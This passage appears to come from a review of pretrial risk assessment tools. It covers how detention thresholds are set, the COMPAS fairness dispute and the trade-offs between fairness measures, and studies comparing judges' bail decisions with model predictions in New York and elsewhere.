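If a month in jail is as bad as an aggravated assault, then *L* = *H* and the threshold for a month's detention to prevent one such assault is 100%, which no tool comes near. Stevenson and Mayson cite a validation of COMPAS in which even the highest-risk group had a 2.5% chance of a violent rearrest within a month. A court would have to jail 40 such people for a month to prevent one violent offence. On the median valuation, that offence would have to be 40 times as bad as an aggravated assault to justify detaining them. A few crimes may be that bad, but a tool that predicts "violent arrest" doesn't distinguish them from other violent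 offences.

The length of detention matters as much as the probability that it will prevent a crime. A developer who reports someone's risk over a six-month case has to compare it with the harm of six months in jail. Comparing it with the harm of a single day would make detention look far less harmful than it is.

Answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence for such a large conclusion. People who have never been in jail or suffered a serious assault may misjudge both, and a median doesn't show how much more some people fear crime. Agreement among respondents with direct experience eases the first concern. The survey also omits the fear crime causes in a neighbourhood and the cost of prosecution, though incarceration has harms and expenses of this kind too, and the authors doubt that including them would change the main result. Even if respondents overstated the harm of jail tenfold,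 the offence in the COMPAS example would have to be four times as bad as an aggravated assault to justify detention. The study doesn't cover detention to prevent flight, so its results don't settle cases where flight is the main concern.

### Why one error makes the news

When a judge releases someone who then kills, reporters can identify the victim and look up who signed the release. When a judge detains someone who would have complied (a false positive), the court sees no crime, just as it would if the detention had prevented a murder. Nobody can therefore show that a particular detained person would have complied.

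Dobbie and Yang describe public outcry and demands for more detention after judges released people whom police later arrested for murder. They suspect such concerns push judges to detain people in borderline cases, but present the evidence as anecdotal. In *Common Law S4 Ep 7*, a University of Virginia School of Law podcast episode, Stevenson says the system values the harms to people in jail "way, way less" than the harms they might have done if released.

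Suppose the two errors are equally bad, so that the formula puts the right threshold at 50%. If this pressure leads a judge to give a false positive only a tenth of the weight of a false negative, the judge's own threshold is 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9%. The judge could then detain far too many people, even while estimating every risk correctly.

Developers face the same incentive, because needless detentions embarrass them far less than serious crimes by released defendants. If a released defendant with a low score commits a murder, the developer may have to explain the score in public, and the obvious fix is to lower the threshold for detention.

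Courts can still use the comparisons between judges described earlier to estimate the total number of false positives, meaning detained people who would have complied if released. If a court published this estimate next to its count of new offences, the public could see both kinds of error.

### Whether liberty belongs in the sum

Many people would refuse to do this calculation because they think the state may never lock up a responsible adult solely to prevent a future crime. Stevenson and Mayson set out this view before arguing within existing law. Understood this way, the presumption of innocence rules out detention for dangerousness altogether. Raising *L* wouldn't capture this objection, because a large enough *H* can outweigh any finite *L*.

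One reply is that governments already detain people without claiming that they deserve it. They quarantine people with infectious diseases, commit some people to psychiatric hospitals and hold others in immigration detention, and the US Supreme Court has long allowed such practices. An objector can still say that the law is wrong, or that a person with an infection differs from one who can still choose not to commit a crime.

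A stronger reply is that refusing to detain people also harms innocent victims. If a court releases 1,605 people and 150 of them are arrested for violence, those incidents happen whether or not anyone weighs them against the harm of detention. The objector can answer that the state wrongs a person when it jails them for something they haven't done, whereas the offender commits the wrong when the state fails to prevent a crime. People who find that distinction decisive will reject the formula whatever numbers go into it.

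The objection is hardest to answer when one compares a defendant with someone the police haven't arrested. No court would jail a defendant's neighbour for having the same 10% risk of violence. The arrest might justify the difference if it made the defendant's welfare count for less, but that seems to assume guilt before trial. Stevenson and Mayson make this point, but they also acknowledge that when someone is credibly accused of threatening a particular person, it can seem unjust to give the two people's welfare equal weight. They do not resolve this conflict.

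Someone who puts rights first could accept a more modest use of the formula. A court can treat it as a minimum test that rules out detention when the score is below the threshold. When the score is above it, the court would still need legal grounds, evidence about the individual and a proper hearing before detaining anyone. Used this way, the formula can only reduce the number of people in jail. The danger is that a busy court will treat a score above the threshold as sufficient reason to detain.

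### When conditions are a third option

The formulas so far compare jail with release on no conditions, but courts can also order supervision, a curfew or a tag. Suppose detention costs 28, supervision costs 10, and the offence would cost 100. With only two options, the court detains anyone whose risk is above 28%. A man with a 40% risk would go to jail. If supervision would reduce his risk to 10%, though, the expected costs are:

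- release without conditions: 40% × 100 = 40;
- supervision: 10 + (10% × 100) = 20;
- detention: 28.

Supervision is now the best choice. The comparison between supervision and detention depends on his remaining risk under supervision, and his 40% risk without it no longer affects that comparison. Most risk scores don't provide the risk under supervision. They predict what people like him did under whatever conditions past judges set. Liu and colleagues draw a general distinction between predicting who will have a bad outcome and knowing whom an intervention would help, and argue that decisions need the second kind of knowledge.

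Supervision can be excessive too. If a woman has an 8% risk and supervision would halve it, supervising her would avert an expected harm of 4 but impose a harm of 10, so the court should release her without conditions. A court that introduces electronic tags as an alternative to jail can easily end up tagging people like her, who would previously have gone home without one.

Cheap measures are easier to justify. Dobbie and Yang cite research in which text-message reminders greatly reduced missed hearings, which suggests that many people who miss court didn't know or remember the date. Money bail seems less effective. They also describe a Philadelphia reform that sharply cut the use of money bail without changing the overall release rate, and neither missed hearings nor new crime rose significantly.

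### Counting what would have happened otherwise

The usual measure of how bad a decision was depends only on the decision and what followed. It gives the same score to detaining a man who would have attacked someone and detaining one who would have gone to work, since in both cases he was detained and committed no crime. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, study measures that also depend on what would have happened under the options the judge didn't choose. Their bail example adds a further loss, which they call regret, when the judge is harsher than necessary.

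When release and detention are the only options, this adds little. If *R* is the regret for detaining someone who would have complied, the expected loss from detention is *L* + (1 − *p*)*R*, and the threshold becomes (*L* + *R*) ÷ (*H* + *R*). With *L* at 1, *H* at 10 and *R* at 2, the threshold rises from 10% to 25%. But a court could get the same threshold without *R* by changing *L* and *H*. Koch and Imai prove that this holds in general for two options if the loss is additive, meaning it is a sum of separate terms for what would happen under each option.

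The results can differ when there is a third option. The table uses the same costs as the supervision example and adds a regret of 10 for detaining someone who would have complied without any conditions.

| | First defendant | Second defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without conditions | 40% | 90% |
| Risk under supervision | 20% | 20% |
| Cost of release | 40 | 90 |
| Cost of supervision | 30 | 30 |
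| Cost of detention, ordinary sum | 28 | 28 |
| Cost of detention, with regret | 34 | 29 |

Both defendants go to jail under the ordinary calculation. When regret is included, the second still goes to jail, but the first gets supervision because there is a 60% chance that he needed no restraint at all. No ordinary calculation could lead to supervision for the first and jail for the second, because both pose the same 20% risk under supervision.

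Whether a court should treat the two men differently is debatable. Supervision would work equally well for both, and the second could fairly object to being jailed for what he would have done under an option nobody was proposing. The method lets a court express a particular view of needless detention, but the court still has to defend that view.

Some statisticians doubt that such sums make sense. In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) answer an objection from Gelman and Mikhaeil based on Russian roulette. If saving a life by choosing one gun counts for half as much as saving a life by choosing the other, the sum can favour a gun with a one-in-six chance of death over one with a one-in-seven chance. Koch and colleagues reply that a preference with the same numbers can be reasonable in a bail court. Suppose a sixth of defendants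 would be rearrested if released and a seventh if given cash bail. A judge who thinks causing a rearrest through bail is twice as bad as failing to prevent one might sensibly choose release. They prove that such preferences are consistent if the judge ranks whole sets of possible outcomes instead of only the outcome that occurs.

The bail example, however, depends heavily on the assumption that a defendant's behaviour under release and under bail is statistically independent, like two separate coin tosses. On that assumption, bail prevents a rearrest for about 14% of defendants and causes one for about 12%, so the doubled weight on causing harm favours release. But the same two rearrest rates would also appear if bail prevented a rearrest for 2.4% of defendants and never caused one. In that case, the judge's weights would favour bail. Nobody can tell from data which is right, because nobody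 can observe the same person both released and on bail.

Additive losses avoid this problem. Calculating the regret in the table requires only the rate of misconduct under each option, not the number of people who would behave well under one option and badly under another. Koch and Imai show that researchers can estimate additive losses if the data include every fact that affected both the decision and the outcome. The same demanding condition limits corrections for missing outcomes.

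## Checking whether errors fall more heavily on some groups

A court can set a threshold that keeps both kinds of error at levels it accepts, yet most of the needless detentions may fall on one group. The totals don't show this, so someone has to count the errors separately for each group. The best-known attempt, in 2016, started a long argument about which errors to count.

### The COMPAS dispute

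Angwin and colleagues began their case that COMPAS is biased with two people from Broward County, Florida. One was an 18-year-old Black woman with a juvenile record, accused of taking a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend. The other was a 41-year-old white man accused of shoplifting tools, who had already served five years for armed robbery. COMPAS scored her risk at 8 out of 10 and his at 3. Two years later she had no new charges, and he was in prison for a warehouse break-in. Two hand-picked cases prove little, and the two people also differed in age, which COMPAS weighs heavily.

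The statistics are in a companion article, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters obtained the county's scores through a public records request and checked who was arrested again within two years. They treated a score of 5 or more as a flag.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
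| Not flagged, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| **False positive rate** | **44.9%** | **23.5%** |
| **False negative rate** | **28.0%** | **47.7%** |
| **Share of flagged people rearrested** | **63%** | **59%** |

The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest whom the tool had flagged. For Black defendants it was 805 ÷ (805 + 990), or about 45%, nearly twice the rate for white defendants. The false negative rate, the share of rearrested people whom the tool had rated low, was much higher for white defendants.

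Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied by pointing to the kind of comparison in the last row, where a flag was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reanalysed the data in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* and found much the same across the three risk bands. Among people rated low risk, 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants had a new arrest. The figures were 53% and 56% for medium risk, and 73% and 75% for high risk. On this evidence, the scores did not exaggerate Black defendants' chance of rearrest, and in the low band they somewhat understated it.

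Flores and colleagues also objected that the developers had designed these scales for people on probation or parole, and that COMPAS has a separate scale for pretrial failure. The objection applies to Broward County as much as to ProPublica, since the county was using them on people awaiting trial. ProPublica did not analyse the failure-to-appear score and excluded arrests for missing court, so the most famous argument about fairness in bail scores does not cover whether people return to court.

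*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) showed that a mistake in building ProPublica's dataset had inflated the overall two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the racial gap remains, but it made the flags look more reliable than they were. With the corrected rearrest rate and the same error rates, about 52% of flagged people were rearrested, compared with the 61% that ProPublica reported.

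### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' findings were compatible. The explanation is an identity that holds for any tool that flags people:

false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × true positive rate

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who fail. The true positive rate is the share the tool flags among people who would fail.

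Suppose PPV and the true positive rate are both 0.6 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 20%, so 200 people would fail. The tool flags 120 of them, and because 60% of flags are right, it must also flag 80 of the 800 who would comply, a false positive rate of 10%. In the second group the base rate is 40%. The tool flags 240 of the 400 who would fail and 160 of the 600 who would comply, a false positive rate of about 27%.

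A developer could equalise the false positive rates by lowering the second group's to 10% while keeping PPV at 0.6, but under the identity that group's true positive rate would have to fall to 22.5%. The tool would then miss more than three-quarters of the people in that group who would fail, compared with 40% in the other group.

In Broward County, the recorded base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Because these rates differ, no imperfect tool can have the same PPV, false positive rate and false negative rate for both groups. Some critics said ProPublica had set its cutoff too low, but Chouldechova also found large gaps in the error rates at a higher cutoff.

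### What each measure protects

| Measure | What must be equal across groups | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Failure rate among people with the same score | A judge's ability to read a score the same way for everyone |
| Predictive parity | Share of flagged people who fail (PPV) | Flagged people, from a flag that is weaker evidence in their group |
| Equal false positive rates | Share flagged among those who would comply | People who would comply, from needless detention |
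| Equal false negative rates | Share missed among those who would fail | Equal access to mistaken leniency |
| Statistical parity | Share flagged | Each group's overall rate of release |

Flores and colleagues favour calibration and similar checks because educational and psychological testing has long used them. ProPublica bases its case on the error rates. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull give a legal argument for a related measure in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022). They argue that a bail judge's only legal objective is to release most people while limiting misconduct, so two people who would behave the same way if released should have the same chance of release. Few people defend statistical parity in this setting, and Chouldechova finds it hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

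The main disagreement is over false positives. Here are two invented groups of 2,000 people, with scores that give everyone's risk correctly.

| Risk | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,650 | 1,000 |
| 30% | 250 | 600 |
| 50% | 100 | 400 |

If the court detains everyone with a risk above 25%, it needlessly detains 225 of the 1,710 people in Group A who would comply (13%) and 620 of the 1,520 in Group B (41%), even though it treats people with the same risk alike. The best argument against using equal false positive rates as a test of bias is that a large gap can appear even when the court holds both groups to the same standard. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, rejects the measure and points out that the usual talk of a "fairness tradeoff" assumes that both measures capture something important.

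Someone in Group B who would have come to every hearing may still object to this. They are three times as likely to be jailed unnecessarily as a similarly law-abiding person in Group A, because their record resembles those of people who miss hearings. The objection is stronger if past discrimination helped produce that resemblance.

Calibration is easy to satisfy, since a tool that gives everyone the average risk is calibrated. If the tool did this only for Group B, giving all 2,000 people a risk of 24%, a court with a 20% threshold would jail all of them, including the 1,000 whose risk is only 10%. So a calibrated tool can still treat one group badly if it relies on poor information about them, and a court should also compare the AUC for each group.

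### What it costs to impose equality

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, worked out which detention rule prevents the most harm under each of several fairness conditions. Without a fairness condition, the best rule applies a single risk threshold to everyone, based on how the harm of detention compares with the harm of the offence. The best rule that equalises detention rates or false positive rates across races generally needs a separate threshold for each race.

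In the example above, raising Group B's threshold to 40% would bring its false positive rate down to 13%, the same as Group A's. The court would release the 600 people with a 30% risk, which would avoid 420 needless detentions but lead to 180 more offences. A threshold of 25% means that the court considers a detention a quarter as bad as an offence, so avoiding 600 detentions counts for as much as preventing 150 offences, and the change does net harm equivalent to 30 offences. The net harm is modest because the people released were close to the threshold. If the right threshold had been 30%, the change would have done no net harm, though the court should then have released Group A's 250 people too.

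Corbett-Davies and colleagues report that the loss of public safety in Broward County could be substantial. Their calculation leaves out long-term effects and assumes the risk scores are correct. That assumption matters a great deal if the arrests behind the scores are biased.

Another approach is to keep one threshold and adjust the scores, for instance by replacing each score with the person's rank within their own racial group. The effect on detention is similar to that of separate thresholds, but a score no longer means the same thing for everyone. A judge may also not realise that anyone has adjusted the scores, whereas separate thresholds at least make the different treatment visible.

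Both approaches use race openly, which is legally risky in the United States. Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* sorts equality measures by the two main legal ideas of discrimination. Disparate treatment concerns the inputs to a decision, above all the deliberate use of race, while disparate impact concerns the results. Under disparate impact, a neutral rule can be unlawful if it harms one group without adequate justification, or if a less harmful rule would serve the same purpose, but these claims rest on statutes that apply only in certain settings. A separate threshold for Black defendants reduces the disparity in results by treating people differently according to race. The constitutional guarantee of equal protection forbids intentional unequal treatment, so a court can't assume that good motives make the adjustment lawful.

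Many models are usually about equally accurate, so a safer first step is for the developer to look for one that has a smaller racial gap and doesn't use race when scoring anyone. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite legal research built on this point. The search might find nothing useful, but a court buying a tool should ask whether the vendor looked for such a model.

Courts can also change what a flag leads to. Chouldechova shows that if everyone flagged gets the same extra penalty, the average gap in punishment between people in the two groups with no later arrest is that penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. In ProPublica's figures, that difference is 21.4 percentage points, so if a flag meant 30 extra days in jail, Black defendants with no later arrest would serve on average 6.4 more days than white defendants with none. The same difference in error rates would hardly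 matter if a flag led to a text-message reminder.

### How the check itself can mislead

All these measures require someone to know who would have failed. As with accuracy, detention hides part of the answer, and here it can reverse the result. Suppose two groups each contain 600 people who would comply, and the tool flags 150 in each, a false positive rate of 25%. Judges jail 20 of the wrongly flagged people in Group A and 100 in Group B. The court's records then cover only those it released:

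- Group A: 130 flagged out of 580, or 22%;
- Group B: 50 flagged out of 500, or 10%.

The group that suffered five times as many needless detentions looks like the better treated one.

Biased arrests can also make a tool that is equally accurate for two groups look more accurate for one of them. In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people each include 200 who offend. In each group, the tool flags 120 of the 200 offenders and 160 of the other 800 people. Police arrest 60% of the offenders in Group A and 30% in Group B, whether or not the tool flagged them. Of the 280 people flagged in each group, 72 are therefore arrested in Group A and 36 in Group B. If arrests are used to measure offending, the flags appear to be right 26% of the time for Group A and 13% for Group B. A developer who tried to correct this difference would raise Group A's scores relative to Group B's, which would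 penalise people for living where policing is heaviest.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai base their case for fairness constraints on this problem. They argue that accuracy should not be measured against biased arrests, as it is in the usual objection that such constraints make predictions less accurate. Bringing two groups' scores closer together may also bring them closer to the true risk. Their argument is correct in the example just given. They also find that models like COMPAS increased the racial bias already in the data.

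Whether it is correct in a real county depends on how far, and in which direction, arrests distort the difference between groups. The two authors say there is no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, because reliable data exist only on arrests. But without data on actual offending, nobody can show that the rates are equal either, or say how much closer the groups' scores should be. The police records on assaults described earlier suggest that for some offences the distortion may even be in the opposite direction. Their argument refutes the claim that fairness must reduce accuracy, but a developer can't use it to choose a constraint.

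### Estimates corrected for missing outcomes

The missing outcomes are the easier problem to solve. The studies by Arnold, Dobbie and Hull use the method described earlier, which extends the trend across judges to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. Doing this separately for each race gives each group's base rate, from which the error rates can be found by subtraction. These numbers are invented, with 1,000 people in each group.

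| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated number who would fail | 300 | 400 |
| Released | 790 | 700 |
| Released and failed (observed) | 195 | 220 |
| Released and complied (observed) | 595 | 480 |
| Release rate among those who would comply | 595 ÷ 700 = 85% | 480 ÷ 600 = 80% |
| Release rate among those who would fail | 195 ÷ 300 = 65% | 220 ÷ 400 = 55% |

The raw gap in release rates between the groups is nine percentage points. The gap is five points among people who would comply and ten among those who would fail. Since 65% of the 2,000 people would comply, the weighted average is 6.75 points. This average measures discrimination because it compares people who would behave alike. The remaining 2.25 points reflect the difference in base rates.

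In New York City, the raw gap in release rates between white and Black defendants was 6.8 percentage points. Arnold and colleagues' most conservative estimate is that 4.2 of those points, or 62%, came from unequal treatment of people with the same potential for misconduct. They found some disparity in the decisions of 87% of judges, with larger gaps among stricter judges and those who saw fewer Black defendants. Both racial bias and judges' use of race as a clue to risk seem to have contributed.

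An algorithm did no better on this measure. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) trained boosted trees on the same city's cases, without using race as an input, and set the model to recommend release for the same share of people as the judges released, 73%. The raw gap in release rates between white and Black defendants was 10.4 points, and the gap between those with the same misconduct potential was 7.9 points. With a simpler regression model, inspired by a widely used pretrial tool, the second gap was 6.7 points.

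The clearest inequality behind the 7.9 points was in mistaken leniency. The published estimates imply that the boosted trees would release about 65% of the white defendants who would go on to commit misconduct, but only 49% of the Black defendants who would. Among people who would comply, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero, so checking only false positive rates could have missed the inequality. Using only released defendants would have lowered the 7.9-point estimate by 1.2 points, so missing outcomes distorted the check much less in New York than in the invented case above.

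In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024; journal version 2025), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull tried to remove the racial gap from a model that adds up 12 facts about the charge and the person's record. An ordinary version of the model gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 points higher than those of white defendants with the same misconduct potential. The gap arose because the inputs differed between Black and white defendants who would behave the same way. For example, the Black defendants were more likely to have a prior felony conviction. The researchers estimated this difference for each input and subtracted it before training the model.

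The gap disappeared, and the model's mean squared error (the average squared distance between prediction and outcome) fell by 12.1%. Two separate changes produced this result, which Arnold and colleagues call "a rare 'free lunch'". Correcting for missing outcomes, with no fairness adjustment, cut the error by about 12.5%. The fairness adjustment itself then made the New York predictions very slightly less accurate.

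The method has two serious limits. First, the adjustment uses each defendant's race, and the researchers say its legal standing is unclear because it reduces the risk of a disparate impact claim but may lead to a disparate treatment claim. Second, "misconduct" still includes arrests, and comparing judges cannot correct any bias in those arrests.

### Women, young people and smaller groups

Most of this research compares Black and white defendants, though a tool's errors can fall just as heavily on other groups. COMPAS overstated women's risk in Broward County, where 47.5% of women rated high risk were arrested again within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating. A court that relied on the rating and set its threshold at a 50% chance of rearrest would treat both groups as above the threshold, although the women's rate was below it. Northpointe sold a version of COMPAS for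 women, but ProPublica found that the county wasn't using it.

Leaving out a protected trait can cause errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note in their 2026 review that a tool that ignores gender can overpredict women's reoffending. Chouldechova mentions that early studies of a federal tool for people under supervision after conviction found it calibrated by race but not by gender. Adding gender to the score would help, but a court would need legal advice first, since judges are not allowed to discriminate by sex even when sex helps predict risk.

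Age is different because most tools count it openly. ProPublica found that defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a raised COMPAS score, after allowing for their record and whether they were later arrested. Some difference is expected, since young people tend to be arrested more. But age barely predicted new crime in Bernalillo County, so the PSA's two extra points for anyone aged 22 or younger are close to a pure penalty for being young there. Such points can also widen racial gaps, because Black defendants in US data tend to be younger than white ones.

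The Indian experiment that swapped Hindu and Muslim names tests whether a model treats otherwise identical files alike, but it doesn't show whether the model makes more errors for one group than the other. Because the Indian datasets record only judges' rulings, a "false positive rate" for Muslims or Dalits computed from them would measure only how often the model disagreed with judges.

Checking one trait at a time can also miss differences in error rates that appear only when traits are combined, a problem that Mitchell and colleagues illustrate with failed lawsuits by Black women in the United States. Suppose the false positive rate is 10% for white men and Black women, and 20% for Black men and white women. If the four groups are the same size, the rate is 15% for men, for women, for Black people and for white people, so separate checks by sex and race would show no difference.

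Checking every combination is the obvious remedy, but it soon leaves groups too small to measure precisely. A county might have records on only 60 Native American women who complied on release. If the tool had flagged 12 of them, the measured error rate would be 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. The court would need to pool several years of cases, or data from neighbouring counties, to tell whether the tool was treating these women fairly.

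## Comparing the model's predictions with judges' decisions

A court that rejects a model for making too many errors still has to decide whom to jail, and its judges make errors too. The important question is whether the model alone would make better decisions than judges alone. Researchers can't answer it by directly comparing the accuracy of their forecasts, because judges don't write forecasts down. The court file shows that a judge released someone or set bail at $5,000, but not whether the judge put the risk of a missed hearing at 10% or 40%.

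### What a fair comparison requires

A judge might release 800 of 1,000 defendants, of whom 80 miss a hearing, while a model recommends releasing only 600, of whom 36 would miss one. The failure rate among released people would be 10% for the judge and 6% for the model. But following the model would mean jailing 200 more people, and any court can reduce missed hearings by jailing more people. If the model also recommended releasing 800 people and only 64 of them missed a hearing, its selection would be better than the judge's.

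Angelova and colleagues explain that if a judge's decisions differ from the model's only in how many people are released, the two will have the same failure rate when their release rates are matched. Any remaining gap comes from a difference in how well they distinguish risky defendants from safe ones.

Judges also get credit in this comparison for what they see in the courtroom. If a judge correctly senses that a defendant is about to leave town and detains him, fewer of the people that judge releases will miss court. It is unclear how much judges use such knowledge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment by Dhami and Ayton (2001) in which a rule using only two factors best matched the bail decisions of 75.5% of participants. Dhami later found the same pattern in real decisions at two British courts. In a 1975 study, judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but seemed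 to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

Judges may also lawfully consider things the model doesn't predict, which makes the comparison harder. An English judge can jail a man because he has threatened a witness, even if he would attend every hearing. A comparison based on missed hearings would count his detention as needless and credit the model for releasing him. Researchers call this the omitted payoff problem, because the comparison leaves out something the judge was trying to achieve. The problem is smaller where the law gives judges a narrow aim, as New York's does to an unusual degree.

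### The New York simulation

The best-known comparison is the 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) reuse its data in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* and describe how the sample was selected. Police made 1,460,462 arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. A judge had to decide on release in 758,027 of these cases. The rest were duplicates, cases that ended at the first hearing or were on course for dismissal, and cases in which the police had only issued a ticket to appear.

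Kleinberg and colleagues trained boosted trees to predict failure to appear from facts the judge also had, such as the current charge and criminal record. They left out race and ethnicity. They then ranked defendants by predicted risk and simulated a court that jailed the riskiest first.

The study's main outcome was failure to appear, although people often quote the result as a 24.7% cut in "crime". The table applies the study's percentages to an invented court in which judges release 730 of 1,000 defendants and 110 of those miss a hearing.

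| | Judges | Model, jailing as many people | Model, allowing as many missed hearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jailed** | 270 | 270 | 157 |
| **Released and missed a hearing** | 110 | 83 | 110 |

The model would reduce missed hearings by 24.7% if the jailing rate stayed the same, or jailing by 41.9% if the rate of missed hearings stayed the same. A court could also choose a smaller reduction in each, but it couldn't have both in full. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a digest of the study's 2017 working paper, other crime would also fall by 11.1% at the same jailing rate, although the model was trained only on missed hearings.

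The gains are possible because judges often jailed safer people than the ones they released. They released about half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%. These released defendants missed court at 3.6 times the overall rate and were rearrested at 2.4 times the overall rate. Releasing them isn't an error in itself, since a court might reasonably decide that a missed hearing seldom justifies jail. But a court that took that view would also release nearly all lower-risk defendants, whereas these judges often jailed them.

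Strict judges in New York detained more defendants than lenient judges did, and the additional defendants came from all levels of predicted risk. If strict and lenient judges had agreed about who was risky, the additional defendants would have been the riskiest of those whom lenient judges released.

Much of the difference between the model's predictions and judges' decisions seems to come from the current charge. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of the findings, judges were most likely to release high-risk people when the charge was minor, and they treated low-risk people as dangerous when it was serious. The charge is the first thing a judge hears about a case, and Sunstein has suggested that judges give it too much weight because it comes to mind easily.

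Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. Following that model would have led to less crime than the judges' actual decisions did. This supports the argument, made earlier for the Indian systems, that imitating judges can filter out their inconsistency. When the New York judges departed from their usual pattern, they lost more through inconsistency than they gained by responding to particular cases.

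### The racial results

The simulated gains shrink only slightly when the release rule also limits racial disparity. Kleinberg and colleagues changed the rule so that Black and Hispanic people made up no larger a share of those jailed than of all defendants. Missed hearings still fell by 23.0%, compared with 24.7% without the limit.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull found, as described in the previous section, that boosted trees trained on the same city's cases widened the racial gap in release rates. Their result differs because they only left race out of the inputs, while Kleinberg and colleagues set a limit on the gap. A court that wants the smaller gap therefore has to aim for it, and if it does so by taking each defendant's race into account, it faces the legal risks already described.

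### What carries the result

The simulation uses the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate what jailed people would have done if released. Rambachan and Ludwig rechecked the assignment and treated it as random among judges working in the same courtroom and shift. This method does not cover people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues tried a range of assumptions about how much unrecorded facts had influenced the decision to detain them.

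This uncertainty affects the projected cut in jailing more than the projected cut in missed hearings. If judges release 73% of defendants, jailing 41.9% fewer people means releasing about 84%. Many of the additional people released would be defendants most judges had jailed, perhaps for good reasons that were not recorded in the file.

The study also assumes that judges were deciding only on the risk that someone would miss court. New York judges may set bail to make sure that people return to court, but not to prevent another crime. They have long ignored this limit and cited flight risk when their real concern was public safety, according to New York Focus' *Death at Rikers* (2021). A judge who jails a man accused of a stabbing may therefore have correctly predicted that he would return to court, but jailed him to protect the public. That would be against the law, but it would not be the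 prediction error that the study describes.

The fall in other crime weakens this objection, because if judges had been accepting more missed hearings in exchange for less crime, following the model should have increased crime. The gains also remained when the researchers allowed for judges' possible leniency towards people with jobs or spouses. But a judge who cares mainly about preventing a rare killing might accept many more arrests for shoplifting, and a percentage that combines different crimes wouldn't show that.

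Money bail also complicates the comparison. The researchers treated each decision as a choice between release and jail, and did not model whether to set bail or how much. Some people were in jail because a judge had set bail that they turned out to be unable to pay. Counting those detentions as the judges' choice may make judges look worse at prediction than they were. A model that released these people would get credit for undoing detentions caused by poverty.

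### Testing judges without assuming what they want

Rambachan and Ludwig use a more cautious test, which makes weaker assumptions about judges' aims. They examine whether any set of preferences, combined with any private information, could make a judge's decisions consistent with accurate predictions. Ludwig also co-wrote the 2018 study, so the reanalysis isn't fully independent.

The test sorts defendants into ten bands of predicted risk, separately for each group that a judge might want to treat differently, such as people of the same race and age group. It then compares two rates:

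- the observed rate of missed hearings among people whom the judge released;
- the highest rate that people whom the judge detained could plausibly have had, estimated from the decisions of more lenient judges.

Suppose that 45% of the people a judge released from the riskiest band missed court, while at most 25% of those the judge detained from the safest band would have. A judge with accurate predictions and one threshold for the whole group releases only people whose risk is at or below the threshold and detains only people whose risk is at or above it. The threshold would therefore have to be at least 45% and at most 25%, which is impossible. Private information can't explain the judge's decisions, because whatever the judge knew, the people released missed court at a higher rate than the people detained could have.

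Rambachan and Ludwig applied this test to the 25 judges with the most cases, who together had decided 243,118. At least five of them (20%) made systematic mistakes about the risk of failure to appear, treating people with high and low predicted risk too much alike. The other judges may also have made mistakes, since the test detects only decisions that no permitted explanation can fit.

The result was similar whether the researchers assumed that judges' preferences depended on nothing in the record, on race alone, on race and age, or on race and whether the charge was a felony. The last assumption partly addresses the concern about the current charge, because the researchers then compare people accused of felonies only with each other. But "felony" covers both a burglary and a stabbing, and a judge could reasonably treat them differently. The researchers accept that they are testing both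 the judges' predictions and their own assumptions about what judges value.

They then simulated replacing judges with a statistical rule. For the judges who made systematic mistakes, the rule did at least as well under every trade-off tested between missed hearings and detention. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the results of replacing all the judges were more ambiguous because they depended on how much harm one attributes to each kind of error. This is probably because some of the other judges have useful information that the rule lacks. The New York data are therefore stronger evidence for helping particular judges than for automating the court.

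### When the tool was harsher than the judges

New York's boosted trees were used only in a simulation. Ben-Michael and colleagues used data from a randomised trial to compare judges with the PSA, a tool that courts use. The judges could release someone on a signature bond, which requires no money up front, or set a small or large cash bail. Following the PSA's recommendations alone would have led to more errors overall than the judges made without it. There would also have been more false positives, meaning here cash bail for people who would not have reoffended without it.

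This is compatible with the New York result, because the two comparisons differ in more than the model. Kleinberg and colleagues held the jailing rate fixed, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations as they stood, with however much cash bail they implied. A tool can rank defendants better than a judge and still cause more needless hardship if the local grid assigns cash bail to too many of them. A court can fix that by changing the grid, but this won't help much if the ranking itself is poor.

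The mid-Atlantic comparison by Angelova and colleagues matched the judges' release rates with the tool's. But those judges had seen the tool's advice, so the finding that most of them did worse than the tool is about how judges use advice, not how they decide without it.

### Lay people against COMPAS

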